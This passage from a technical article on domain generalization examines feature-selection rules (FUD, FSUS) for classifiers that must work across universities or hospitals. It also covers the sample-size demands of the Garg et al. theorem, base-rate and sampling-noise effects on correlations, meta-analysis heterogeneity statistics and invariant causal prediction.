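The two scores can still disagree, because the *T*-statistic divides by the variation and FSUS subtracts it. A word with correlations of 0.020, 0.021, 0.019 and 0.020 has a *T*-value of 49, higher than "student", although it is almost useless as a predictor. Its FSUS score is 0.02. If there were 80 universities and the correlations of "19" had the same mean and spread, its *T*-value would rise from 2.2 to 9.7, but its FSUS score would not change. The *T*-statistic tests whether a feature helps on average over domains, and with enough domains one can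 become confident of that even for a feature that often fails. It therefore fits Foster and colleagues' aim of a low average error over new domains. FSUS is better for avoiding features that fail in some domains.

### Choosing β and α

The threshold β must be above the lowest correlation of each feature we want to remove, but no higher than that of any feature we want to keep. In the invented example, any β above 0.05 and up to 0.18 keeps "student" and "office" and drops "19". In real data, the gap between the two groups is seldom this clear.

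A high threshold also removes rare words, even very reliable ones. Suppose 20% of pages are by faculty and the rest by students, and a word occurs on 5% of the faculty pages and none of the student pages. Any page with the word must be a faculty page, but the word's correlation with the label is only 0.20. If the task has many such words, a threshold of 0.25 would discard all of them, although together they might identify a large share of the faculty pages.

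In the invented example, "19" ranks ahead of "office" only when α is below 0.59, and its score is negative when α exceeds 1.25. Every α above 0.59 ranks the three words in the same order, so setting it to 2 rather than another value in that range makes no difference here. The choice matters more for features whose correlations vary moderately across domains, because a larger α replaces them with features whose correlations are weaker but steadier.

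If a feature's correlations over all possible domains followed a normal distribution, then with α = 2, about 98% of domains would have a correlation at least as strong as the feature's score. A feature with a score of 0.17, for example, would have a correlation of at least 0.17 in nearly every new domain. But the 98% is only a rough guide, because four domains give a poor estimate of a standard deviation.

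FSUS is less strict than FUD only when there are enough domains. No number in a set of *d* can lie more than $\sqrt{d-1}$ standard deviations from the set's mean, so with five or fewer equal domains, every correlation is within two standard deviations of the mean. With α = 2, a feature's score therefore can't exceed its weakest correlation, and any feature whose score reaches β would also pass FUD at β. In this sense, FSUS is the stricter rule for the four universities.

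With more domains, an occasional failure lowers a feature's FSUS score less. A feature with a correlation of 0.50 in 19 domains and 0 in the twentieth scores 0.26, while FUD drops it at any positive threshold. With three domains at 0.50 and one at 0, the FSUS score is −0.06. Whether one failure in twenty should matter depends on the application. It probably shouldn't for a filter that sorts web pages, but it may for a diagnostic model that a hospital will rely on.

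One can choose β, α or the number of features by leaving out each training domain in turn, as described earlier. Jiang and Zhai found the best *b* for each training species and averaged these values, because a single average score would mostly reflect the species whose gene names are easiest to find. Treating each domain separately is sensible, but their validation sentences came from species also in the training data, so they measured only in-domain accuracy.

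Garg and colleagues fixed α at 2 and mention that choosing it by validation error made their results slightly worse. They do not give figures for this or explain how they chose 2. The results with the tuned value would be more relevant to someone who has to choose α without seeing the test data.

### What the guarantee assumes

Garg and colleagues prove that FUD works under four assumptions. There must be a set *R* of robust features with the following properties.

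- *Noiselessness*: some classifier in the chosen family predicts the label from the features in *R* without ever making an error.
- *Independence*: the values of the features in *R* have the same joint distribution in every domain.
- *Correlation*: every feature in *R* has an absolute correlation with the label above 1.1β over all domains together.
- *Idiosyncrasy*: for every feature outside *R*, there is a probability of more than 10% that a randomly drawn domain is one where the feature's absolute correlation is below 0.9β.

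Numbers other than 1.1, 0.9 and 10% would also work, but the proof needs more data the closer the first two are to 1 and the closer the third is to 0. The 2020 preprint introduces *R* as a subset of the *d* domains, but the algorithm makes clear that it must be a subset of the *n* features. This mistake doesn't affect the argument.

Noiselessness and independence together are a very strong assumption. If the robust features have the same distribution everywhere and always determine the label, then the label's base rate and its correlation with each robust feature are the same in every domain. The university data do not meet this condition, because the base rate in the test data was about twice that in the training data.

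The correlation assumption rules out features that are informative only in combination. For example, a label might be positive when exactly one of two features is present, with each feature occurring independently in half the examples. Together the features determine the label, but each has a correlation of 0 with it, so FUD would drop both.

Idiosyncrasy requires every feature outside *R* to be weak in some domains. The word "thesis" is never weak, but its overall correlation is too low for it to belong to *R*, so the theorem does not cover data that contain such a word. A spurious feature with the same correlation in every domain, such as the chest tubes mentioned earlier, has to count as robust. FUD keeps it, and this is correct under the theorem, because the guarantee concerns only new domains drawn from the same distribution as the training domains.

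### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 6 of Garg and colleagues states that, under these assumptions, FUD produces a classifier with an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of domains *d* and the number of examples per domain *m* are of the order

$$d = O\!\left(\log\frac{n}{\delta}\right), \qquad m = O\!\left(\frac{VC(\mathcal C)}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\log(n/\delta)}{\beta^4\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

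The symbol *O* means "up to a constant factor", and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. $VC(\mathcal C)$ is the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of examples that the family's classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with 547 yes-or-no features, it is 548.

The main idea of the proof is that FUD very probably selects exactly the robust features, after which the problem is an ordinary one.

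If one label is extremely rare, step 1 very probably returns a constant prediction, which is accurate enough. Otherwise, with enough examples in each domain, all the measured correlations are within 0.1β of their true values.

A robust feature has a true correlation above 1.1β in every domain, because independence and noiselessness make its correlation the same everywhere. Its measured correlation is therefore above β in every domain, so FUD keeps it.

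An idiosyncratic feature has a true correlation below 0.9β in more than 10% of domains. If the training domains include at least one of these, the measured correlation there is below β and FUD drops the feature. The chance that the *d* training domains include none of them is at most 0.9^*d*, which the proof requires to be at most δ/(10*n*). There are at most *n* idiosyncratic features, so the chance that any survive is at most *n* × δ/(10*n*) = δ/10.

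The last step is to learn a classifier from the robust features. These features have the same joint distribution with the label in every domain, so the examples from all domains can be treated as one large sample from a single source. Standard learning theory then bounds the classifier's error.

### How many domains the proof needs

The condition 0.9^*d* ≤ δ/(10*n*) gives the number of domains, *d*, needed for *n* features. With 547 features and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.0000091, so *d* must be at least 111, while Garg and colleagues had four training universities.

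The number of domains needed depends heavily on how often the idiosyncratic features are weak. If each is weak in half of all domains instead of a tenth, the condition becomes 0.5^*d* ≤ δ/(10*n*), and 17 domains are enough.

| Share of domains where an idiosyncratic feature is weak | Chance that it survives 4 domains | Chance that it survives 10 domains | Domains the proof needs for 547 features |
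|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.35 | 111 |
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.06 | 41 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.001 | 17 |

If a vocabulary contained 500 idiosyncratic words, each weak at 10% of universities, about 328 of them would pass a comparison of four universities. If each were weak at half the universities, only about 31 would pass. These figures assume perfectly measured correlations, so they account only for chance in which universities are sampled.

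The number of features matters much less. Going from 547 features to a million raises the required number of domains from 111 to 182, because that number grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. A theorem by Foster and colleagues gives a similar figure. It allows up to (δ/2)*e*^(*d*/8) features for *d* domains, so 547 features with δ = 0.05 require 80 domains. It assumes that each feature's covariances with the label are spread symmetrically around their mean, and it guarantees only that the estimated mean is accurate relative to that spread. The two theorems therefore guarantee different things, but both require many more than four domains.

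Comparing four domains can still be worthwhile, because the features most likely to pass are those that are seldom weak. If the domains are a random sample, a feature that is weak in a share *w* of domains passes *d* domains with probability (1 − *w*)^*d* and is then weak in the next with probability *w*. The chance that it passes four domains and is weak in a fifth is therefore *w*(1 − *w*)⁴, which is at most about 8%, reached at *w* = 0.2. With ten domains, the limit is 3.5%. This guarantee is much weaker than the theorem's, since 8% of 547 words is 45 words, but it needs no assumption about how often idiosyncratic features are weak, and it better describes what a few domains can achieve.

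### How many examples the proof needs

The requirement on the number of examples per domain is even further from practice. It rests on Lemma 7, which Garg and colleagues prove in an appendix. If the base rate lies between *v* and 1 − *v*, then the measured correlation is within *t* of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

$$m \ge \frac{2048\,\log(8/\delta)}{t^4 v^2}.$$

Under the lemma, measuring a single correlation to within 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 2.6 billion pages at a base rate of 20%. FUD with β = 0.15 needs an accuracy of 0.1β = 0.015 for 547 words at 111 universities simultaneously, which raises the requirement to about 19 trillion pages from each university. The four training universities had between 157 and 198 pages each.

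These numbers are so large because the proof requires the measured share of each of the four combinations of feature and label to be within $t^2v/64$ of its true value. For an accuracy of 0.1 and a base rate of 20%, that is 0.003 percentage points. The number of examples required grows with the inverse square of this tolerance, which produces both the 2048 and the fourth power of *t*.

The proof needs such precision because the lemma makes no assumption about how common the feature is, and correlations of rare features are very unstable. If a university has 180 pages, 36 of them by faculty, and a word occurs on just two faculty pages, its correlation with "faculty" is 0.21. If one of those two pages were a student's instead, the correlation would be 0.08. In their experiments, Garg and colleagues avoided the most unstable correlations by removing all words with fewer than 50 occurrences.

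For a reasonably common word with a correlation near zero, the usual normal approximation gives much smaller numbers. About 400 pages are enough to measure one correlation to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. But even by this more realistic calculation, measuring all the correlations together as accurately as the proof requires would take nearly 130,000 pages per university. Theorem 6 therefore can't certify a selection made on real data of ordinary size.

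### What the theorem does establish

The theorem shows that the number of domains FUD needs depends on the number of features and on δ, but not on the target error. Once there are enough domains to expose the idiosyncratic features, more examples from the same domains can reduce the error further. Garg and colleagues point out that one can always learn from many domains by taking one example from each, since these examples are an ordinary random sample, but with this approach a lower error rate requires more domains. For a linear classifier with 547 features and a target error of 5%, the usual estimate of VC dimension divided by error rate suggests about 11,000 domains, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

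Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) object in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that the general framework of Garg and colleagues measures the average error over domains. An average error of 25% could mean that a classifier is always right in three quarters of the domains and always wrong in the rest. The objection is correct for the framework but barely affects Theorem 6. If FUD selects exactly the robust features, their distribution and their relation to the label are the same in every domain, so the classifier has the same error rate in each. The objection applies again when the independence assumption fails, as it probably does in most real data.

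Dwork and colleagues also show how much the theorem depends on its assumptions. They assume only that some classifier in the family does reasonably well in every domain, and they choose the classifier with the lowest error in its worst training domain. For some families of classifiers and domains, the number of domains this method needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. For a linear classifier, the VC dimension grows with the number of features, whereas the number of domains FUD needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

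Other guarantees differ similarly in how many domains they need. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) studies classifiers that are calibrated in every training domain, meaning that 70% of the examples they assign a 70% probability are positive. It proves that, for certain linear models, such a classifier ignores all spurious features if there are about as many domains as spurious features. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) claims the first algorithm that provably recovers an invariant predictor from a number of domains that grows more slowly than the number of spurious features. Its proof also uses a linear model, with what the paper calls "fairly special assumptions".

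The difference probably arises because several spurious features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose someone downloaded the student pages at 19:00 for universities A and B, and at 20:00 for C and D. The tokens "19" and "20" are then each useless at two universities, but a page that contains either token is a student page at all four. A method that searches over combinations of features can find this rule, and may need data from many more universities to find one that contradicts it. FUD judges each token separately, so it drops both.

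## When the comparison removes good features or keeps bad ones

FUD and FSUS both treat a change in a feature's correlation as a sign that the feature is unreliable. But the correlation can also change because the domains have different base rates, the samples are small, or the feature is rare in some domains. And removing an unreliable feature helps little if the remaining features still reveal which domain an example came from.

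### Different base rates

Suppose a feature occurs in a share *a* of the positive examples and a share *b* of the negative ones. With a base rate of *q*, its overall share is *p* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, and the share of examples with both the feature and the positive label is *r* = *qa*. The numerator of the correlation, *r* − *pq*, then equals *q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*), so

$$\rho = (a-b)\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)}}.$$

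*Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table* splits the correlation the same way, into a difference between two rates and a factor that depends only on the totals. That factor changes with the base rate even if *a* and *b* stay the same.

A feature that occurs in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives has a correlation of 0.60 with the label at a base rate of 50%, where *p* is also 0.50 and the square root is 1. At a base rate of 10%, *p* is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and the correlation falls to 0.6 × √(0.09/0.1924) = 0.41.

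| Base rate | Share of examples with the feature | Correlation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 | 16 |
| 34.2% (Mount Sinai) | 41% | 0.58 | 16 |
| 10% | 26% | 0.41 | 16 |
| 1.2% (NIH) | 21% | 0.16 | 16 |

At the pneumonia rates of the two large hospitals in the X-ray study, FUD with a threshold of 0.2 would drop this feature, even though the feature separates ill from healthy patients equally well at both. FSUS also wrongly penalizes the feature, but less severely. If the feature's correlation is 0.60 in two domains and 0.41 in two others, it scores 0.32 and ranks below a feature with a steady correlation of 0.35.

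Different base rates can also hide a real change in how a feature relates to the label. For example, a feature might occur in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives in a domain where 10% of examples are positive, but in 70.5% of positives and 29.5% of negatives in a domain where 50% are positive. Its correlation with the label would be 0.41 in both.

A sign of this error is that the correlations of many features rise and fall together with the base rate while their rates within each class stay about the same. The error probably had little effect on the selection by Garg and colleagues, because their four training universities had base rates of 20% to 24%. Over that range, the correlation of the 80/20 feature would vary only from 0.51 to 0.54.

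The remedy is to compare *a* and *b* directly, or compare the odds ratio, which is *a*/(1 − *a*) divided by *b*/(1 − *b*). The odds ratio is 16 for the 80/20 feature at every base rate and 5.7 for the 70.5/29.5 feature, so comparing it also makes the hidden change visible.

Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, prefer the odds ratio for a related reason. A correlation between two yes-or-no variables can reach 1 only if both are equally common, while the odds ratio has no such limit. In their data on cars overtaking a cyclist, the cyclist wore a helmet in 48.8% of cases, and 4.7% of cars passed at an unsafe distance. Even if every unsafe pass had involved a helmet, the correlation would have been only 0.23.

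The odds ratio has drawbacks too. A word on 0.8% of faculty pages and 0.05% of student pages also has an odds ratio of about 16, but it helps with hardly any pages. The ratio is also zero or undefined when one of the four counts is zero. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviews, that software then usually adds 0.5 to each count, which tends to pull the estimate towards no difference.

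Another option is to weight the examples so that positives and negatives each carry half the weight in every domain, and then compute correlations as before. The 80/20 feature then has a correlation of 0.60 in every domain, and the thresholds keep their usual scale. But if a hospital contributes 1,000 images and only 12 show pneumonia, those 12 carry half the weight in that hospital's correlation.

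Researchers should choose the measure before looking at the correlations. Deeks and colleagues warn that picking whichever measure is most consistent in the data at hand can make the results look more precise than they are.

### Chance variation in small samples

The standard error of a weak correlation is about 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of examples. With 160 pages it is about 0.08, so a word's measured correlation would differ from one university to the next even if its true correlation were the same at all of them.

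With four universities of this size, chance alone gives a stable word an average FSUS penalty of 0.13 at α = 2. In 5% of cases the penalty exceeds 0.22, and in another 5% it is below 0.05. If all 547 words in the vocabulary were perfectly stable, about 27 would still look quite unstable and another 27 very stable.

Chance affects FUD mainly by removing good features. A word with a true correlation of 0.20 at every university has only about a 29% chance of reaching a threshold of 0.15 at all four. It would need a true correlation of about 0.3 to pass nine times out of ten. But a word that is strong at three universities and useless at the fourth passes only about 6% of the time.

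Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine several trials of one treatment, and their usual test is Cochran's *Q*. Applied to correlations, it is

$$Q = \sum_{e=1}^{d} \frac{(\hat\rho^{(e)} - \bar\rho)^2}{\sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard error in domain *e* and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation, with more weight on the more precisely measured domains. If the true correlation is the same everywhere, *Q* averages *d* − 1, or 3 for four domains, and exceeds 6.25 only 10% of the time.

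A second statistic, *I*², estimates how much of the variation is real:

$$I^2 = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d-1}{Q}\right).$$

The table covers "office" and "19" from the earlier example and a third invented word, "seminar", whose correlations are 0.32, 0.12, 0.26 and 0.14. The calculations assume 160 pages per university and a standard error of 0.08 for every correlation. That standard error is accurate only for weak correlations, but the correlations for "19" vary so much that the inaccuracy hardly matters.

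| Word | Mean correlation | *Q* | *I*² | Real standard deviation, τ | FSUS score | Score with τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "office" | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| "seminar" | 0.21 | 4.3 | 30% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| "19" | −0.375 | 56.6 | 95% | 0.34 | −0.23 | −0.30 |

"Office" and "seminar" have the same mean correlation, but FSUS almost eliminates "seminar" because of variation that could easily be due to chance. One can correct for this by subtracting the squared standard error from the variance of the measured correlations, which gives an estimate of the real variance, τ². For "seminar", that is 0.0092 − 0.0064 = 0.0028, so τ is 0.05. Using τ in place of the standard deviation raises the score of "seminar" from 0.04 to 0.10. The score of "19" falls slightly because this variance uses the divisor *d* − 1.

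For FUD, one can use shrinkage, which moves each measured correlation towards the mean and keeps only the share of its difference from the mean that seems real. When the standard errors are equal, that share is *I*². The 0.12 for "seminar" at the second university becomes 0.21 − 0.30 × 0.09 = 0.18. The four values now run from 0.18 to 0.24, so "seminar" passes a threshold of 0.15, which it failed before. But shrinkage can also hide a real failure. If "seminar" is useless at the second university, 0.18 is a worse estimate than 0.12.

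With only four domains, these statistics are unreliable. Suppose a word's true correlation varies across domains with a standard deviation of 0.08, the same as the sampling error. *Q* exceeds 6.25 for such a word only 37% of the time, so a low *Q* doesn't show that a feature is stable. *Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses of Genome-Wide Association Investigations* calls the *Q* test "grossly underpowered" in a similar situation, where geneticists test many features in few datasets.

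Testing many features also produces false positives. Among 547 stable words, about 55 would exceed 6.25 by chance. A standard correction raises the limit to about 21, but the test then detects only words whose correlations have a standard deviation above about 0.18.

*I*² is also biased when there are few domains. In *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses*, von Hippel (2015) finds that it averages 12% for seven studies that do not differ. The same calculation gives 14% for four such studies. He also reports that it averages 52% for seven studies when the true figure is 80%. The 52% seems to be a mistake, because his formula gives 70% before negative values are rounded up to zero, and rounding up can only increase the average.

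In large samples, the comparison can remove good features because even small differences between correlations can give a high *I*². With the numbers of images from the NIH and Mount Sinai, correlations of 0.20 and 0.22 would give an *I*² of 92%, although the difference hardly matters for prediction. For data of this size, τ is more useful than *I*² because it measures how much the correlations vary, in units of correlation.

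A prediction interval estimates the range in which a new domain's true correlation is likely to fall. With the formula from Deeks and colleagues, the 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.34 for "office" and −0.02 to 0.44 for "seminar". They recommend such intervals only when there are about five or more studies, and the calculation assumes that the true values follow a normal distribution.

One can also check for chance variation by shuffling the domain labels among examples of the same class and recomputing the scores. Shuffling keeps each domain's size and base rate but removes any other real difference between domains. If the penalties are about as large as before, the selection mostly reflects noise and base rates.

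The corrected score treats stability as a matter of degree. Zhong, Pan and Lei (2024) defend this view in *Bridging Domains with Approximately Shared Features*, using a model in which each feature's weight varies randomly between domains. Some weights vary a little around a useful average, while others vary a lot around zero. They argue for keeping features with the first kind of weight, even though these features are not strictly invariant. Their theory assumes some labelled target data for adjusting the model, so it supports this advice less directly when no such data is available.

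### Rare and local features

If a word never occurs in a domain, or occurs in every example, its correlation with the label there is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. Replacing the missing value with 0 treats a lack of evidence as evidence of no correlation. A word that has a correlation of 0.40 in three domains and is absent from the fourth would then fail FUD and get an FSUS score of −0.05, whereas leaving out the fourth domain would give it a score of 0.40.

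Deeks and colleagues describe the same choice for medical trials. When combining odds ratios, reviewers usually exclude a trial if nobody in either group had the event being studied, because such a trial gives no information about the direction or size of the effect.

We may learn just as little from a word that occurs only a few times. *Rarity of microbial species* examines whether a correlation is "testable", meaning that the most extreme result possible with the given counts would be unlikely by chance. Suppose a university has 160 pages, 32 of them by faculty. A word on only one page has a 20% probability of being on a faculty page by chance, so it is not testable at the 5% level. A word on two pages has a 3.9% probability of being only on faculty pages by chance, so two pages are just enough.

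But a word typical of students must appear on at least 13 pages to be detected, because a word unrelated to the label that appeared on fewer pages would often be absent from all 32 faculty pages by chance. Garg and colleagues required at least 50 occurrences. If a word's 50 occurrences were spread evenly over different pages of the training data, it would be on only about 11 of 160 pages, which is too few to detect it even if only students use it.

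A selection rule can handle these cases as follows.

1. Mark a feature as "no evidence" in any domain where it never varies or is not testable.
2. Apply the threshold or the FSUS penalty only to the remaining domains.
3. Require evidence from a minimum number of domains, such as three.
4. List the features that fail only this last requirement, and have someone who knows the data decide about them.

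The last step is necessary because an informative local word such as "delicious" can look the same as a local artefact. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from film reviews, where "ambitious" is informative and the director's name "Spielberg" is a shortcut. Its method therefore also checks each word by replacing it with synonyms.

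Their method's precaution against noise can also make this problem worse. It lowers a word's importance score by λ/log(1 + *c*), where *c* is the number of occurrences, so that rare words don't score highly by accident. With λ = 4 and natural logarithms, a word loses 0.6 if it occurs 1,000 times and 3.6 if it occurs twice. The method then looks for words that are important in one dataset but not in another, so the adjustment makes a word like "delicious" look more suspicious. The choice of λ also matters, since only 56% of the top 50 words stay the same when it goes from 4 to 10.

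Keeping a local feature is less risky if its absence carries little information. If "delicious" occurs in 5% of good restaurant reviews and no bad ones, its absence raises the odds of a bad review by only about 5%. But if "19" occurs on 70% of student pages and no faculty pages, its absence more than triples the odds that a page belongs to faculty. At a university where nobody's pages contain "19", a model using it would label too many students as faculty.

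Theory also gives some support for keeping local features. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that relying only on features invariant across domains raises an upper bound on the error in a new domain, though the error itself may not rise.

*Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* (2021) describes a case where such features do harm. Its model used background colour to help recognize handwritten digits. When the yellow background that went with the digit 2 in training appeared behind the digit 1 in the new domain, accuracy on the digit 1 fell by 40%. Such a switch is unlikely in the real world, according to the paper, but that seems optimistic for features like "19" that come from how someone collected the data.

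### Remaining traces of the source

Dropping "19" removes only one trace of when and where the pages were downloaded. The same page headers may contain server names, file formats and dates, which a classifier can still combine to identify the university. It can then predict the label from the university's base rate, as the X-ray network did with its two hospitals.

Features that each reveal little about the data source can identify it when combined. Suppose 200 words each occur on 55% of pages at one university and 45% at another, independently of each other. One word identifies the university correctly only 55% of the time, but counting how many of the 200 occur on a page identifies it about 92% of the time. Each word may have nearly the same correlation with the label at both universities, so comparing correlations would not detect that the words together identify the university.

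*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) describes earlier work in which a neural network turned images of tissue slides into lists of numbers, called embeddings. On a two-dimensional map, these embeddings clustered by medical centre.

One can check for such traces by training a second classifier to predict the domain from the selected features. It should be the same type as the final model, since a linear classifier may miss combinations that a decision tree could use. One then compares its accuracy on new examples from the same domains with the accuracy of always guessing the largest domain, which would be 28% for the four training universities.

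If base rates differ between domains, even a perfect feature helps predict which domain an image came from. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and a feature always matches the pneumonia label. Guessing "Mount Sinai" for every positive image and "NIH" for every negative one would be right 66.5% of the time. It is therefore better to run the check separately on positives and negatives, where the label can't help identify the domain.

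*Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization* (2019) sets a similar limit for methods that train a model to hide the domain. The model's features may carry as much information about the domain as the label does. Reducing domain information below that level also removes information needed to predict the label.

Even if the selected features predict the domain within one class, they may not be harmful. One university's pages may be longer, for example, so that many words occur more often there but still indicate the same thing about the author. *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* analyses a setting in which every feature carries some information about the domain, yet a classifier that works in all domains exists. Dropping every feature that helps identify the domain would leave that classifier with no features.

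Features may not generalize even if they can't be used to predict the domain. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) constructs a case in which a predictor gives no information about the domain within each class but still fails in a new domain.

One can test whether recognizing the source affects predictions by resampling the training data so that every domain has the same base rate, retraining the model, and comparing both versions on a held-out domain. If the original does better on the training domains but worse on the held-out one, it was probably using the source to predict the label. Resampling discards data, however. Equal base rates also don't stop a model from combining the source with a feature whose correlation with the label changes sign between domains, so the held-out result still matters.

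## Testing sets of features and learned representations for stability

Even after correcting for base rates and sampling noise, correlations are not fully comparable across domains, because they also depend on how much the feature varies within each domain. A feature's correlation with the label can therefore differ between domains even if its effect on the label is the same in all of them, and more data doesn't fix this. Comparing regressions instead avoids this problem. Because a regression can include several features, the question then becomes which *sets* of features are stable.

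### The same slope with different correlations

Suppose the label *Y* is a number that arises by the same rule in every domain: *Y* = *X*₁ + noise, where the noise has variance 1. If *X*₁ has standard deviation *s*, its correlation with *Y* is

$$\rho = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+1}}.$$

The correlation between *X*₁ and *Y* is 0.45 for *s* = 0.5, 0.71 for *s* = 1 and 0.95 for *s* = 3, while the slope of the regression of *Y* on *X*₁ is always 1.

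We now add a second feature, *X*₂ = *Y* + further noise. It is an effect of *Y*, like the reading of an instrument that measures *Y* more precisely in some places than in others. The table shows what we would find in three domains with unlimited data.

| | Domain A | Domain B | Domain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of *X*₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Variance of the noise in *X*₂ | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
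| Correlation of *X*₁ with *Y* | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Correlation of *X*₂ with *Y* | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Slope on *X*₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope on *X*₂ alone | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Slopes on *X*₁ and *X*₂ together | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.20 |

Comparing correlations favours the wrong feature here. With α = 2, FSUS scores *X*₂ at 0.77 and *X*₁ at 0.47, and FUD with a threshold of 0.5 keeps *X*₂ and drops *X*₁. But the regression on *X*₁ alone is the only one that is the same in all three domains.

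A pooled regression on both features predicts *Y* as 0.64*X*₁ + 0.36*X*₂. Its mean squared error averages 0.64 over the three domains and is below 1 in each, whereas *X*₁ alone has an error of 1. But in a new domain with a poor instrument, where the noise in *X*₂ has variance 25, the pooled regression has an error of 3.7, while the error with *X*₁ alone is still 1.

### Invariant causal prediction

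Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, look for the causes of a variable *Y* by testing which regressions stay the same across domains. They assume that *Y* depends on its direct causes by the same rule in every domain, whatever happens to the other variables. Regressing *Y* on all its direct causes should then give the same result in every domain. The faster of their two versions works as follows.

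1. Choose a subset of the features, starting with the empty set, and fit one regression of *Y* on that subset to the data from all domains together.
2. Compare the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values, in each domain with those in the other domains. A *t*-test compares their means and an *F*-test their variances, with a correction for the number of domains.
3. Reject the subset if the combined *p*-value is below a chosen level α, such as 5%. Otherwise accept it.
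4. Repeat this for every subset, and output only the features that belong to all the accepted subsets.

For a yes-or-no label, they suggest fitting a logistic regression and comparing the mean residuals. The residuals for the four subsets in the example above have the following variances.

| Subset | Domain A | Domain B | Domain C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 1.25 | 2.00 | 10.00 | Rejected |
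| *X*₁ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Accepted |
| *X*₂ | 0.23 | 0.67 | 2.86 | Rejected |
| *X*₁ and *X*₂ | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.93 | Rejected |

The method outputs *X*₁ because *X*₁ varies more in some domains than in others, the same difference that caused FUD and FSUS to make errors. If *X*₁ had the same distribution in every domain, *Y* would too, so the empty set would pass the test and the output would be empty.

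The method runs 2^*p* tests for *p* features but needs no correction for multiple testing. Its output contains only the features common to all accepted subsets, so if the test accepts the set of true direct causes, every feature in the output is a direct cause. A valid test rejects the true set with probability at most α, so this holds with probability at least 1 − α. The confidence intervals for the coefficients contain the true values with probability at least 1 − 2α, because an interval can miss the true value even when the test accepts the true set.

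This guarantee covers only false inclusions, so the empty set satisfies it despite missing every cause. Suppose the data also contain *X*₁ in different units as a third feature. Either version of *X*₁ alone then passes the test, and the output is empty because these two accepted subsets share no features. With a single domain the output should also be empty, because no other domain can provide evidence against the empty set. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that the output easily becomes empty when the domains do not differ enough.

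Adding domains has the opposite effect here from in FUD. With unlimited data, a new domain can only rule out more subsets, so the set of features common to all the remaining subsets can grow but not shrink. Peters and colleagues prove that in a linear Gaussian model the method finds all direct causes if there is one undisturbed domain and, for each feature, another domain where only that feature was disturbed. For *p* features, this requires *p* + 1 domains. Two domains are enough if the noise in every feature changes by a random amount between them.

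The method also assumes that nothing changes the label except through its causes, which is a serious restriction for text. The words on a web page are mostly effects of the author's position, and the share of faculty pages differs between universities. Suppose "lab" occurs on 80% of faculty pages and 10% of student pages everywhere. In the training data of Garg and colleagues, 22% of pages belong to faculty, so a page with "lab" would have a 69% chance of being a faculty page. In their test data, 47% of pages belong to faculty, so the chance would be 88%.

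*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* defines a feature as stable if the label is independent of the domain given the feature. By that definition "lab" is unstable here, although its rate within each class is the same in every domain. Weighting the examples to give every domain the same base rate, as described earlier, makes "lab" stable in this case. Without this weighting, the test may reject every subset of useful words.

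### Choosing a subset for prediction

A feature can help prediction without being a cause. Suppose an instrument in the example also gives *X*₃, another reading of *Y*, with noise of variance 1 in every domain. The regression on *X*₁ and *X*₃ is then also the same in every domain, and its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for *X*₁ alone. Invariant causal prediction still outputs only *X*₁, which is correct for finding the causes of *Y* but not for predicting it.

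In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) also test every subset. To suit prediction, they then choose the accepted subset with the lowest error on validation data from the training domains. In this example, that subset is *X*₁ with *X*₃. When all domains are identical, every subset passes, so their method uses all features, while invariant causal prediction uses none.

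Their main theorem is that no predictor has a lower maximum squared error than the one based on the chosen features, across all new domains in which the label has the same distribution given those features. Training data can show that this distribution was the same in past domains, but not that it will be the same in the new one.

They also examine the average case, using a model in which a feature *Z* equals γ*Y* plus noise and γ varies randomly between domains. If γ averages zero, leaving *Z* out gives an average error in new domains no higher than that of pooled regression. If γ has a nonzero average, this is guaranteed only when γ varies enough. Dropping a feature whose relationship to *Y* varies only slightly between domains can therefore increase the average error.

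Small samples affect the two methods differently. A test with little data rarely rejects anything. Invariant causal prediction therefore accepts more subsets and returns fewer features, so its mistakes are usually causes it fails to include. Subset search lets unstable subsets through and may then pick one because it has the lowest validation error. The usual 5% level does not protect against this. Raising the level makes subset search stricter, and lowering it to zero turns it into pooled regression.

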